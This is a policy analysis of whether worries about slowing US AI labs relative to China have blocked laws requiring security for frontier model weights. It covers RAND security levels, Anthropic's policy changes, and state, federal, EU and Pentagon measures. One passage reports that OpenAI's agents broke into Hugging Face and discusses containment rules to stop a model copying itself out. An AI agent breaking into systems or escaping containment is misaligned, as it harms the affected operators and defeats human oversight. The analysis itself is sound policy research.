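The argument had changed little by September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Leavy (2026) took the opposite view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026) described it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

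Outright objections to protecting weights seem much less common in public. Few people want to argue that American models should be easier for China to steal. Companies can also raise awkward objections with officials in private, so public statements may understate the opposition.

The clearest public statements come from people and companies that favour strong security in principle. One is Google's worry about "innovation costs" at SL4. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, was more direct. Giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the measures needed to stop the best-resourced states from stealing weights "seem incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company".

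Most other AI rules, such as a requirement to test models longer before release, delay American labs without setting China back. A requirement to secure model weights also delays the labs, but it may keep China from stealing a model. In an essay on how the AI race might stand in 2028, Anthropic urged the United States not to "make it easier for the CCP to catch up" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Someone could use that sentence to argue for or against a security mandate, depending on whether they think China gains more from theft or from an American slowdown.

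### Which costs come from the mandate itself

Some of the harm opponents predict would come from the security and some from making it compulsory. An air gap delays researchers by the same amount whether a company's board or Congress orders it. A law adds reports, inspections and perhaps waiting for approval. If an inspector had to approve every change to the design of a weight enclave and took ten working days each time, a lab that made one such change a month would be waiting for approval nearly half the time. A regulator could avoid most of that delay by inspecting changes afterwards, but a thief might then find a weakness before the inspector did.

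Anthropic's ASL-3 standard gives some idea of how a security rule affects a lab, since the company had publicly committed to meeting it. According to Karnofsky, the standard prompted a concerted effort across the company and led it to build up its security capacity faster. But most of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data could leave its systems. He worried that Anthropic had therefore neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all kinds of attack.

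Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required stopping even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders, and Karnofsky believed Anthropic would probably have met that weaker requirement without the bandwidth limits. If a company's own staff can disagree this much about its standard, a vaguely worded law could lead several companies to spend heavily on the wrong protections. Karnofsky also warned that when people think a requirement is unreasonable, they tend to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

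The country could lose foreign-born researchers if a mandate tied access to citizenship or a government clearance, and some of those excluded might go to work in China. A mandate that accepted private vetting, as the draft SL5 standard does, would exclude fewer people.

Rules can also go out of date, and a legislature may need years to make changes that a company can make in weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could automate research. In April it had to clarify what it meant by doubling the rate of progress, and in July it revised the threshold again. Staff had asked whether the threshold would be met if AI greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic decided that it would not, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

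A law could leave the details to a regulator, or require a result without listing the controls. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry take the second approach, with an outside body judging each developer's argument that its systems are safe. Karnofsky compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration's process, in which the developer has some freedom in how it makes its case but must cover certain topics. Such a rule would stay useful longer than a list of controls. But it would be less predictable, so a lab might build an expensive facility and then fail to convince the regulator.

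### If every American lab had the same rule

Most of these costs depend on how well legislators write the law. The lack of an equivalent rule for Chinese labs is harder to fix. Aschenbrenner gave the usual reply in 2024, that a rule for every American lab would at least keep any one of them from falling behind the others because of security.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices from outside, reached a similar conclusion from the companies' own plans. He thought SL3 or SL4, the most their published policies then offered for powerful AI, would be very inadequate. But he expected no company to adopt SL5 without coordination, because adopting it alone would make a company less competitive, except perhaps for government contracts. He wanted each company to say what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and to admit when it was doing less.

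A simple example shows what coordination can achieve. Suppose two American labs are equally advanced and six months ahead of China. Strong security slows a lab's research by 10% for a year, so the lab loses 1.2 months. It also cuts the chance that China steals the lab's model from 50% to 5%. Any theft happens at the end of the year and lets China catch up completely with that lab. Thefts at the two labs are independent.

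| Labs with strong security | How the labs compare after a year | US lead if China steals nothing | Chance of at least one theft | Average US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Level | 6 months | 75% | 1.5 months |
| One | The secure lab is 1.2 months behind | 6 months | 53% | 2.9 months |
| Both | Level | 4.8 months | 10% | 4.3 months |

When only one lab adopts the security, only its research slows, and it falls behind its American competitor. The United States benefits somewhat, though probably less than the table shows, because a thief kept out of the secure lab would put more effort into the other. When both labs adopt it, neither loses ground to the other, and the average US lead over China is longest.

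Before theft is counted, the mandate still shortens the country's lead over China by 1.2 months, which one lab acting alone would not have done. Coordination therefore answers the companies' objection better than the national one. The mandate helps the United States in this example only because it prevents so much theft. If a theft would erase only half the lead, the average lead would be about 3.8 months with neither lab secured, 4.4 with one and 4.6 with both, so securing the second lab would add very little. If, in addition, each lab's risk of theft fell only from 10% to 1%, the mandate would shorten the average lead from 5.4 months to 4.8, so someone who thinks theft is that unlikely is right that the mandate would help China.

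An agreement with China could reduce the remaining disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic's policy also recommends that countries harmonise their rules, and notes that developers in a credible shared regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. That would allow weaker and less disruptive security. But the United States would have to trust the country it most expects to steal its models, and it could not easily tell whether China's intelligence agencies were complying.

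### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a lab deciding that it could not commit to strong security on its own. Until February 2026, the policy implied that the company would stop training and deploying models if it could not protect them adequately. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic's announcement described a collective action problem and several other difficulties.

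One was that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By then its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this sort of evidence persuaded few people.

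It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and, citing RAND on SL5, doubted that a company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic considered defining its higher levels so they would be easy to reach, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

Karnofsky's defence was more specific about speed. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough for the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. For example, the company might have had to limit its models to very few uses.

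He thought such a slowdown would be a mistake for Anthropic because some competitors would take advantage of it. They would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff, while Anthropic would look alarmist. He also thought a company has more influence when it is ahead, since an offer to call the race a draw is most credible when it comes from the leader.

Karnofsky denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to. He thought some companies close to the frontier did not want restraint at all. If so, a voluntary agreement would fail even if every lab could check on the others, because some would refuse to sign. A law doesn't need their consent, so his argument against acting alone is also an argument for a mandate. He accepted that governments could not leave the problem to the companies.

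Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause if it had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. A mandate that took effect when a lab reported a dangerous ability would create the same pressure in every lab. Legislators could reduce that pressure by having outside tests or the amount of computing power used in training determine when the mandate takes effect.

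### The case against the change

One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's post, wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Some had said that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not. The critic had always thought this goal unachievable and had told them so, but most dismissed the concern. On this account, Anthropic had won trust for years with a promise that outsiders could already see was unrealistic, rather than discovering in 2026 that state-proof security was too difficult. The comment is one person's recollection, but Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy.

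Williams and Freund were more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They first reacted rather negatively, but came to think that openly admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor that seemed likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, but the 2024 version let it lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections.

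The most important change they identified was to the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might often lead to the same result if Anthropic had perfect information about its competitors. But when it doesn't know what competitors are doing, the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards, while the new one does not require them.

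Williams and Freund also argued that if Anthropic really believed it faced a collective action problem, it should have pressed harder for regulation. They wanted it to promise more on its own too, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals. That kind of promise would be a useful compromise for security, because hiring engineers and designing secure buildings slows research much less than making researchers work in those buildings.

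Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes slow down alone. In an April revision of its policy, it stated that it might pause even when the policy did not require it to. In November it announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic would use the time to work on new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Johnson described it as a delay to the model's release, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, called it a training delay, which would set the company back more than a release delay.

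A lab slowed by 10% would take about 14 months to fall six weeks behind, so competition evidently does not rule out a delay of that size. But the new protections were meant to guard against unauthorised hacking, not theft of the weights. Six weeks is also far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought state-proof security might take. The delay weakens the claim that no lab can risk slowing down at all, but it does not make unilateral SL5 look much more likely.

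### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safeguards, like Anthropic's, can depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends its measures to the whole industry. It says they would protect society only if all relevant organisations did something similar, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others do.

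| Policy | How safeguards depend on competitors | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection | It must confirm the facts rigorously, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It may not adopt its recommended measures if others don't | The clause sets none |
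| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It must match its competitors if all of them can show that they have contained catastrophic risk | It must have strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model |

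Anthropic's current policy has two other provisions of this kind. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to copy it, but need not delay its models. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current.

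OpenAI's clause gives the strongest protection on paper because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to weaken its safeguards. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors, by contrast, applies only if certain conditions are known to hold, so one secretive competitor is enough to keep it from applying. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether they hold.

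A company that published enough detail to prove it had reached SL4 would also tell attackers a lot about its defences. Stein-Perlman thinks security is so opaque that a company cannot simply demonstrate its level, so each will reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. Karnofsky likewise wrote that it was very hard for Anthropic to know how well its competitors were protected, or even how capable their unreleased models were.

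Secrecy would also be a problem under a mandate. Without inspections, the most careful lab would slow down, while a dishonest one could file the same paperwork and carry on as before. This would leave the careful lab at the same disadvantage as if it had acted alone. Inspectors could fix this by reviewing the evidence in private and publishing only whether each lab passed. Their reports could also provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's promise requires.

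Anthropic has begun a version of this with its embedded evaluators, and Amodei wants legislation to require them throughout the industry. People with such deep access could verify a lab's security much better than a reviewer who only reads its documents. But a foreign intelligence service could also bribe or blackmail them, so they would need the same vetting as the staff they work beside.

Tighter security can make oversight harder within a company as well. Until July, Anthropic's policy promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. The policy now guarantees only that at least 200 employees will get the full version, because some of the information may need to be restricted further. That is sensible protection against spies, but it means fewer people can notice if a report is misleading.

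### What labs have asked governments for

Anthropic asked for government help with security well before it changed its policy. In its March 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan, it recommended classified and unclassified channels for intelligence agencies and AI labs to share information about threats, faster security clearances for people in the industry, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. All three would make strong security easier to achieve, and the first two would do so without slowing researchers.

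Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, later went further in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that developers of advanced models must meet strong security standards for their weights. His position partly answers Williams and Freund, who had criticised Anthropic's lobbying in March. It is also evidence against the claim that AI companies are united against security rules.

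In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of these headings is about protecting weights. But if labs had to slow down anyway, security might delay their research less, because they could do some of the security work while they waited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noted that OpenAI also wanted to pace development.

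Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI would be a mistake, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. He accepts the premise of the China objection but not its conclusion that American labs must go as fast as they can. His position is consistent if the American lead is long enough for labs to use some of it on safety. Going slower also makes preventing theft more important, because rivals can catch up more easily.

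Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means supporting rules that benefit a company at its competitors' expense. The suspicion is reasonable when a company asks the government to require something the company already does. It is less reasonable for SL4, which Anthropic has not claimed to meet. The largest labs could still afford to comply with an SL4 mandate more easily than smaller ones, unless it exempted companies without frontier models. In its policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work.

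Karnofsky described a further obstacle from his experience of policy discussions. Officials cared enormously about which safety measures were feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and they were much readier to require practices that companies had already adopted. This can work well for ordinary safeguards, which one lab tries and the law later extends to the rest. But it creates a deadlock for SL4 and SL5, because labs will not adopt such disruptive security until the government requires it of everyone, and officials are reluctant to require it until a lab has shown that it can be done.

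## Has the argument about speed held back security mandates?

No legislature appears to have voted on a rule requiring SL5, so there is no known case of the speed argument defeating one. But since 2024, lawmakers and officials in the United States and Europe have addressed the protection of weights in at least nine laws, rules and proposals. A few set a standard for labs to reach, while most only required labs to describe the protection they had chosen. The objections to each one, and what happened to its security terms, give some idea of how much the speed argument mattered.

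### California's veto and the laws that followed

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, came closest to imposing a general duty to protect weights. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to put in place reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections against unauthorised access, including by "advanced persistent threats" (hacking groups, usually working for a state, that stay inside a network for months). The bill named no security level, so a court would have had to decide what was reasonable. A court could hardly have demanded SL5, which RAND had just judged impossible, but it might have settled on something like SL3 or SL4.

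OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California, and that federal policy should protect America's lead. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that the letter criticised none of the bill's provisions. Other opponents focused on liability for harm, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and the effect on open-weight models. Legislators cut several parts of the bill that August, partly at Anthropic's request, but kept the security duty.

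Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller models proved just as dangerous. He also worried that it could curtail innovation. The speed argument therefore contributed to the veto, but he did not object to the bill's requirements for protecting weights.

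Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which has no such duty. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders, but each company chooses its own level of security and may withhold details that would help an attacker. A company has to report a theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so it would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and quietly used it for research.

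New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 called for protections against "sophisticated actors". Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. It argued that such laws would slow American progress and help China win the AI race. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, in which he described a race with adversaries for supremacy. Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53.

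Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as similar to the California and New York transparency laws, differing mainly in its independent audits. The Illinois law is stronger than the other two because an auditor can catch a lab that breaks its own security promises. But if a lab has promised only SL3, an audit against that promise would not move it closer to SL5.

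New York and Illinois passed their laws even though a president and a well-funded campaign forcefully made the China argument. This is weak evidence about whether an SL5 rule could pass, because publishing a security plan barely slows a lab, while opponents of an air gap would have a much stronger argument about speed. If ten people at a lab of 2,000 prepared the documents full-time, they would be 0.5% of its staff, and few of them would be researchers.

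### The export rule that Commerce withdrew

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the most detailed set of binding security terms for weights so far. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, mainly limited exports of advanced chips. But it also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the bureau would refuse applications by default. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries would not need a licence if the data centre receiving the weights met certain conditions by January 2026.

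Some of the conditions came from existing standards. The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for commercial cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and guards or intrusion detectors had to allow a response within 15 minutes. Anyone with unescorted access needed vetting, and people who had worked for the Chinese government or military were to be excluded.

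Other conditions were specific to AI. The weights had to sit on machines that no other organisation used. The operator had to review every interface to the weights, work out how fast it needed to send data, and cap it at that rate. Any interface fast enough to transmit the weights within six months had to be a narrow one built for a task such as answering customers' queries. For a ten-terabyte model, that threshold is about 0.6 megabytes a second, half the rate in the SL5 example in which copying took three months.

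These requirements roughly match SL3, with a few stricter features. They did not require an air gap or restrict researchers' interactive work. They applied to weights held abroad, so a lab could keep the copies its researchers used in the United States and leave their work unchanged. The bureau also considered the speed argument, citing American technological leadership as a reason to give companies time before they had to comply.

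On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the bureau now held that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risk, noted that these reasons matched the industry's criticisms and that Nvidia had been the most prominent opponent. Nvidia objected to limits on selling its chips.

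The innovation argument therefore helped to end a rule that contained real weight security terms. But the main dispute was over chips and which countries would face limits, and the weight terms seem to have been dropped along with the rest. If they had been the problem, the administration could have removed them alone and kept the chip limits. As the law firm Steptoe pointed out, the weight terms would have been the first American export controls on model weights, and the administration was planning a replacement rule. When it withdrew the old one, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler promised to keep American AI "out of the hands of our adversaries".

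### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the law another way.

The code's third draft, from March 2025, went further than any legislature has. It required companies to reach at least RAND's SL3 and to aim for SL4 or SL5 where the risk justified it. The final safety and security chapter drops RAND's levels. Each company now defines its own security goal, which must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it expects. The company must then encrypt its unreleased weights, restrict who can reach them, screen people with access and have outsiders review its defences, or take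 other measures that achieve the same ends.

This still amounts to something like SL3, and a company that expects attacks by a state must plan for those too. The code also exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can download. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so the duty to protect a given frontier model may not last long.

Some objections to the code were about speed. Meta refused to sign and warned that the code would hold back frontier AI in Europe. Google signed but expressed concern that the rules could slow European development. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US government was pressing Brussels to reject the draft. None of this establishes why the drafters removed SL3. They may have given in to companies, or not wanted to base European rules on an American think tank's scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google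 all accepted the final version, which suggests that big labs can tolerate a rule set at about the security level they have already reached.

### The Pentagon's contract terms

The only American law that moves toward state-proof security is *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence authorization act, which became law in December 2025. It orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI the department acquires and to write that framework into contracts. In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring called this "an important first". The framework will cover model weights, source code and the methods used to develop a model, so it protects algorithmic secrets as well.

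Security must be proportional to the danger the system would pose if someone stole or tampered with it. For the most capable models, the strictest tier must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government's name for systems used for intelligence, military command or classified information. The government typically keeps its classified networks separate from the internet and limits them to people with clearances. A tier modelled on these networks could therefore reach SL4 and include some of the measures in the draft SL5 standard.

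Congress also wrote the speed argument into the law, which requires the Secretary to weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits. This is the clearest case of the argument shaping a weight security provision. The argument did not stop Congress from passing the provision, but it led Congress to leave the terms to the Pentagon, which may make them strict, weak, or strict for very few models.

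How much the framework slows research will depend partly on which copies of the weights it covers. The law's definition could include the copies that a contractor's own researchers use, and the whole lab might then have to change how it works. But Congress also asked for narrowly tailored requirements. If the Pentagon applied those requirements only to the copy its own staff used, the contractor's researchers would hardly notice.

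The law required a progress report within 180 days but set no deadline for the framework itself. Congress told the Pentagon to build the framework on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks that defence contractors protect sensitive information. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the department suspended the programme's second phase on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start. The programme covers defence contractors of all kinds, so general impatience with paperwork explains the suspension better than a fear of slowing AI research. A companion provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), called for a report on AI threats and defences by the end of August.

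### Washington in late 2026

The federal government's attitude toward AI risk changed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws, and called the shift after the announcement remarkable. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cyber defence, which IAPP saw as a move toward oversight of the most powerful models. The order still rejected the idea that security requires licensing AI development, as the Washington Examiner noted.

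Trump's statements in November were mixed. Early in the month, Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The first remark would allow rules only if they did not slow the United States too much, while the second would exclude an SL5 mandate regardless of its effect on the race with China.

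The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It came out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Under that draft, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish frameworks covering the cybersecurity of nonpublic weights (Roll Call, 2026). Like SB 53, the draft would require disclosure without setting a level of security. Obernolte promised to regulate "without undermining American innovation" and to keep the United States the global leader (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

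Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the act, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Containment rules are meant to keep a model from getting out by itself, but they could also help protect weights from theft. For example, a cap on outgoing data that stops a model from copying itself elsewhere would also slow a human thief.

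Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, seems to go further on security. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, attacked most of it but praised its "good provisions on AI company security protocols" as an improvement on the FRONTIER Act. Hashim did not mention a required security level. The draft would also bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. That would make it hard for the department to require SL4 or SL5 later under a general security duty, even if the threat grew.

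The draft's enforcement terms are also poorly suited to preventing theft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A lab with weak security might have a 50% chance of having its weights stolen within a year, but the government would struggle to show that any particular disaster was imminent.

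Critics attacked this draft for being too weak, and the loudest objections were not about slowing American labs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law.

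Hashim wrote that both bills would also override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state that wanted to require SL4 might then be unable to, even if Congress had chosen not to require it. People who want national rules often argue that differing state laws slow companies down, so the speed argument could block future security mandates even though it did not stop the current state laws.

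| Measure | Terms on weights | Nearest level (approximate) | Main gap from SL5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Reasonable protection, including against state-backed hackers | SL3 to SL4 | No defined standard | Veto in September 2024 |
| AI diffusion rule | Detailed conditions for weights held abroad | SL3 | No air gap, no effect on weights at home | Withdrawal in May 2025 |
| EU code of practice | A security goal set by the company, covering non-state attackers and insiders | SL3 | State attacks covered only if the company expects them | In force |
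| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | A published account of the company's protections | Company's choice | No minimum | Law |
| NDAA section 1513 | Contract terms, with a top tier similar to national security systems | SL4 or above, if the Pentagon chooses | Covers only the Pentagon's suppliers | Law, with contract terms still to come |
| FRONTIER Act | A published account of the company's protections | Company's choice | No minimum | Before Congress |
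| Anthropic's draft | Provisions on company security | No level reported | Commerce could not set standards later | Under revision |

### What else explains the outcome

Weight security terms became weaker in three of these cases. SB 1047 would have imposed a security duty, which SB 53 replaced with disclosure. New York's governor negotiated a weaker RAISE Act that was closer to SB 53, and Europe's drafters removed SL3. All three changes replaced a standard set by lawmakers or officials with one that the company sets for itself. The speed argument could explain these changes, but several other explanations fit just as well.

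Many opponents dislike AI regulation of almost any kind. Leading the Future invoked China in opposing the RAISE Act, which would have affected research far less than an air gap would. When people make the same argument against rules that impose heavy burdens and rules that impose almost none, we learn little about which burdens they object to. Even if the measures in the SL5 standard imposed no burden at all, some of these opponents would probably still oppose a mandate.

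The lack of an agreed standard was a more practical obstacle. Until the draft SL5 standard appeared in March 2026, a legislator who wanted more than "reasonable" protection had little to refer to beyond RAND's levels. Commerce solved the problem by borrowing FedRAMP High, a standard written for cloud services, and Congress by telling the Pentagon to write a new one. The European draft is a partial exception because it named RAND's levels without a full list of controls, but only as goals, and it left companies to work out how to reach them.

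A lack of attention also seems to have held back mandates. The race with China was no less intense after April 2026 than before, yet the White House and Congress became much more interested in AI security once Mythos Preview had made the danger vivid. If concern about speed had been the only thing holding them back, Mythos Preview should have changed little. The new proposals still relied on audits, disclosure and voluntary help, and did not require labs to withstand attacks by a state.

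Distrust of the government may explain the weakness of Anthropic's draft better than concern about speed does. Hashim thought the company was trying to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. He quoted Mowshowitz's judgement that Anthropic worried more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. The company had reason to be wary after the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June.

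That episode is also evidence that the government does not always put speed first. The administration was willing to slow a leading American lab for what it saw as a security reason, cutting off the lab's foreign staff from its best models, although it reversed the decision within three weeks.

The speed argument has probably made American AI rules weaker in general, and it may have discouraged people from proposing SL4 or SL5. The evidence does not show that it defeated a weight security requirement that would otherwise have passed. Until 2026, the lack of a standard and of attention seem to have mattered at least as much, and both are now smaller obstacles. An SL5 bill introduced in 2027 could therefore be the first whose outcome the speed argument decides, especially since SL5 would slow research far more than anything legislators have considered.

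### Which documents would settle it

Some of the relevant evidence may already be public, because the Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments on the diffusion rule until 15 May 2025. Those comments would show whether companies objected to the rule's terms on securing weights or only to its chip limits. The case that speed was decisive would be much stronger if companies had estimated how much the weight terms would slow their research, and the bureau had cited those estimates in internal memos as a reason for withdrawing the rule.

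For SB 1047, the most useful records would be the advice Newsom's staff gave before the veto and the letters companies sent privately. For the European code, the most useful would be the comments on the March 2025 draft and the drafters' notes on why they dropped SL3. If the drafters wrote that companies could reach SL3 but would fall behind American or Chinese rivals by doing so, that would suggest the argument about speed mattered. If they worried instead that RAND's levels were too vague to enforce, the lack of an enforceable standard would be the better explanation.

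Proposals that never became public are harder to trace. A congressional office might have drafted an SL4 requirement and dropped it after a company or an official warned about China. To show that this happened, a researcher would need the abandoned text, the warning, and some sign that the sponsor had the votes or at least intended to go ahead. An email that mentioned China would not be enough, because nearly everyone in this debate mentions China.

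The Pentagon may produce the best document on this question. Section 1513 requires it to weigh slower AI development against better security, so its officials will have to estimate the size of the slowdown. If they publish that analysis or give it to the congressional defence committees, it could show which strict terms they considered, which they rejected, and whether a figure for lost research speed was the deciding factor.

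## Can the cost be reduced by preparing early or by automation?

A windowless, shielded building takes years to construct, but it doesn't slow research until people have to work in it. A lab could introduce code signing and two-person approval much sooner, but those rules would slow research every day they applied. A lab could therefore reduce the slowdown by doing the lengthy preparation now and imposing the daily restrictions only when a model is valuable enough to need them. People who work on SL5 call this SL5 optionality.

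### Building now and switching on later

The SL5 Task Force's mission is to give frontier labs the option of adopting SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want the labs to be ready for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to activate it within six months of deciding to. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, puts the activation time at three to six months.

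The lab can complete activation in six months only if it has already finished everything that takes longer. Besides the buildings, it needs enough vetted staff to guard the weights and run the secure rooms, and chips with the right security features. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab has to press manufacturers for these features while they are still designing the chip. The lab could then spend the six months moving its models and research tools onto the isolated network and teaching researchers to work there.

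Sella Nevo proposed a national version of this plan in an essay for IFP. The White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year sprint across the defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to harden and rewrite insecure software. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials, and companies would have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found.

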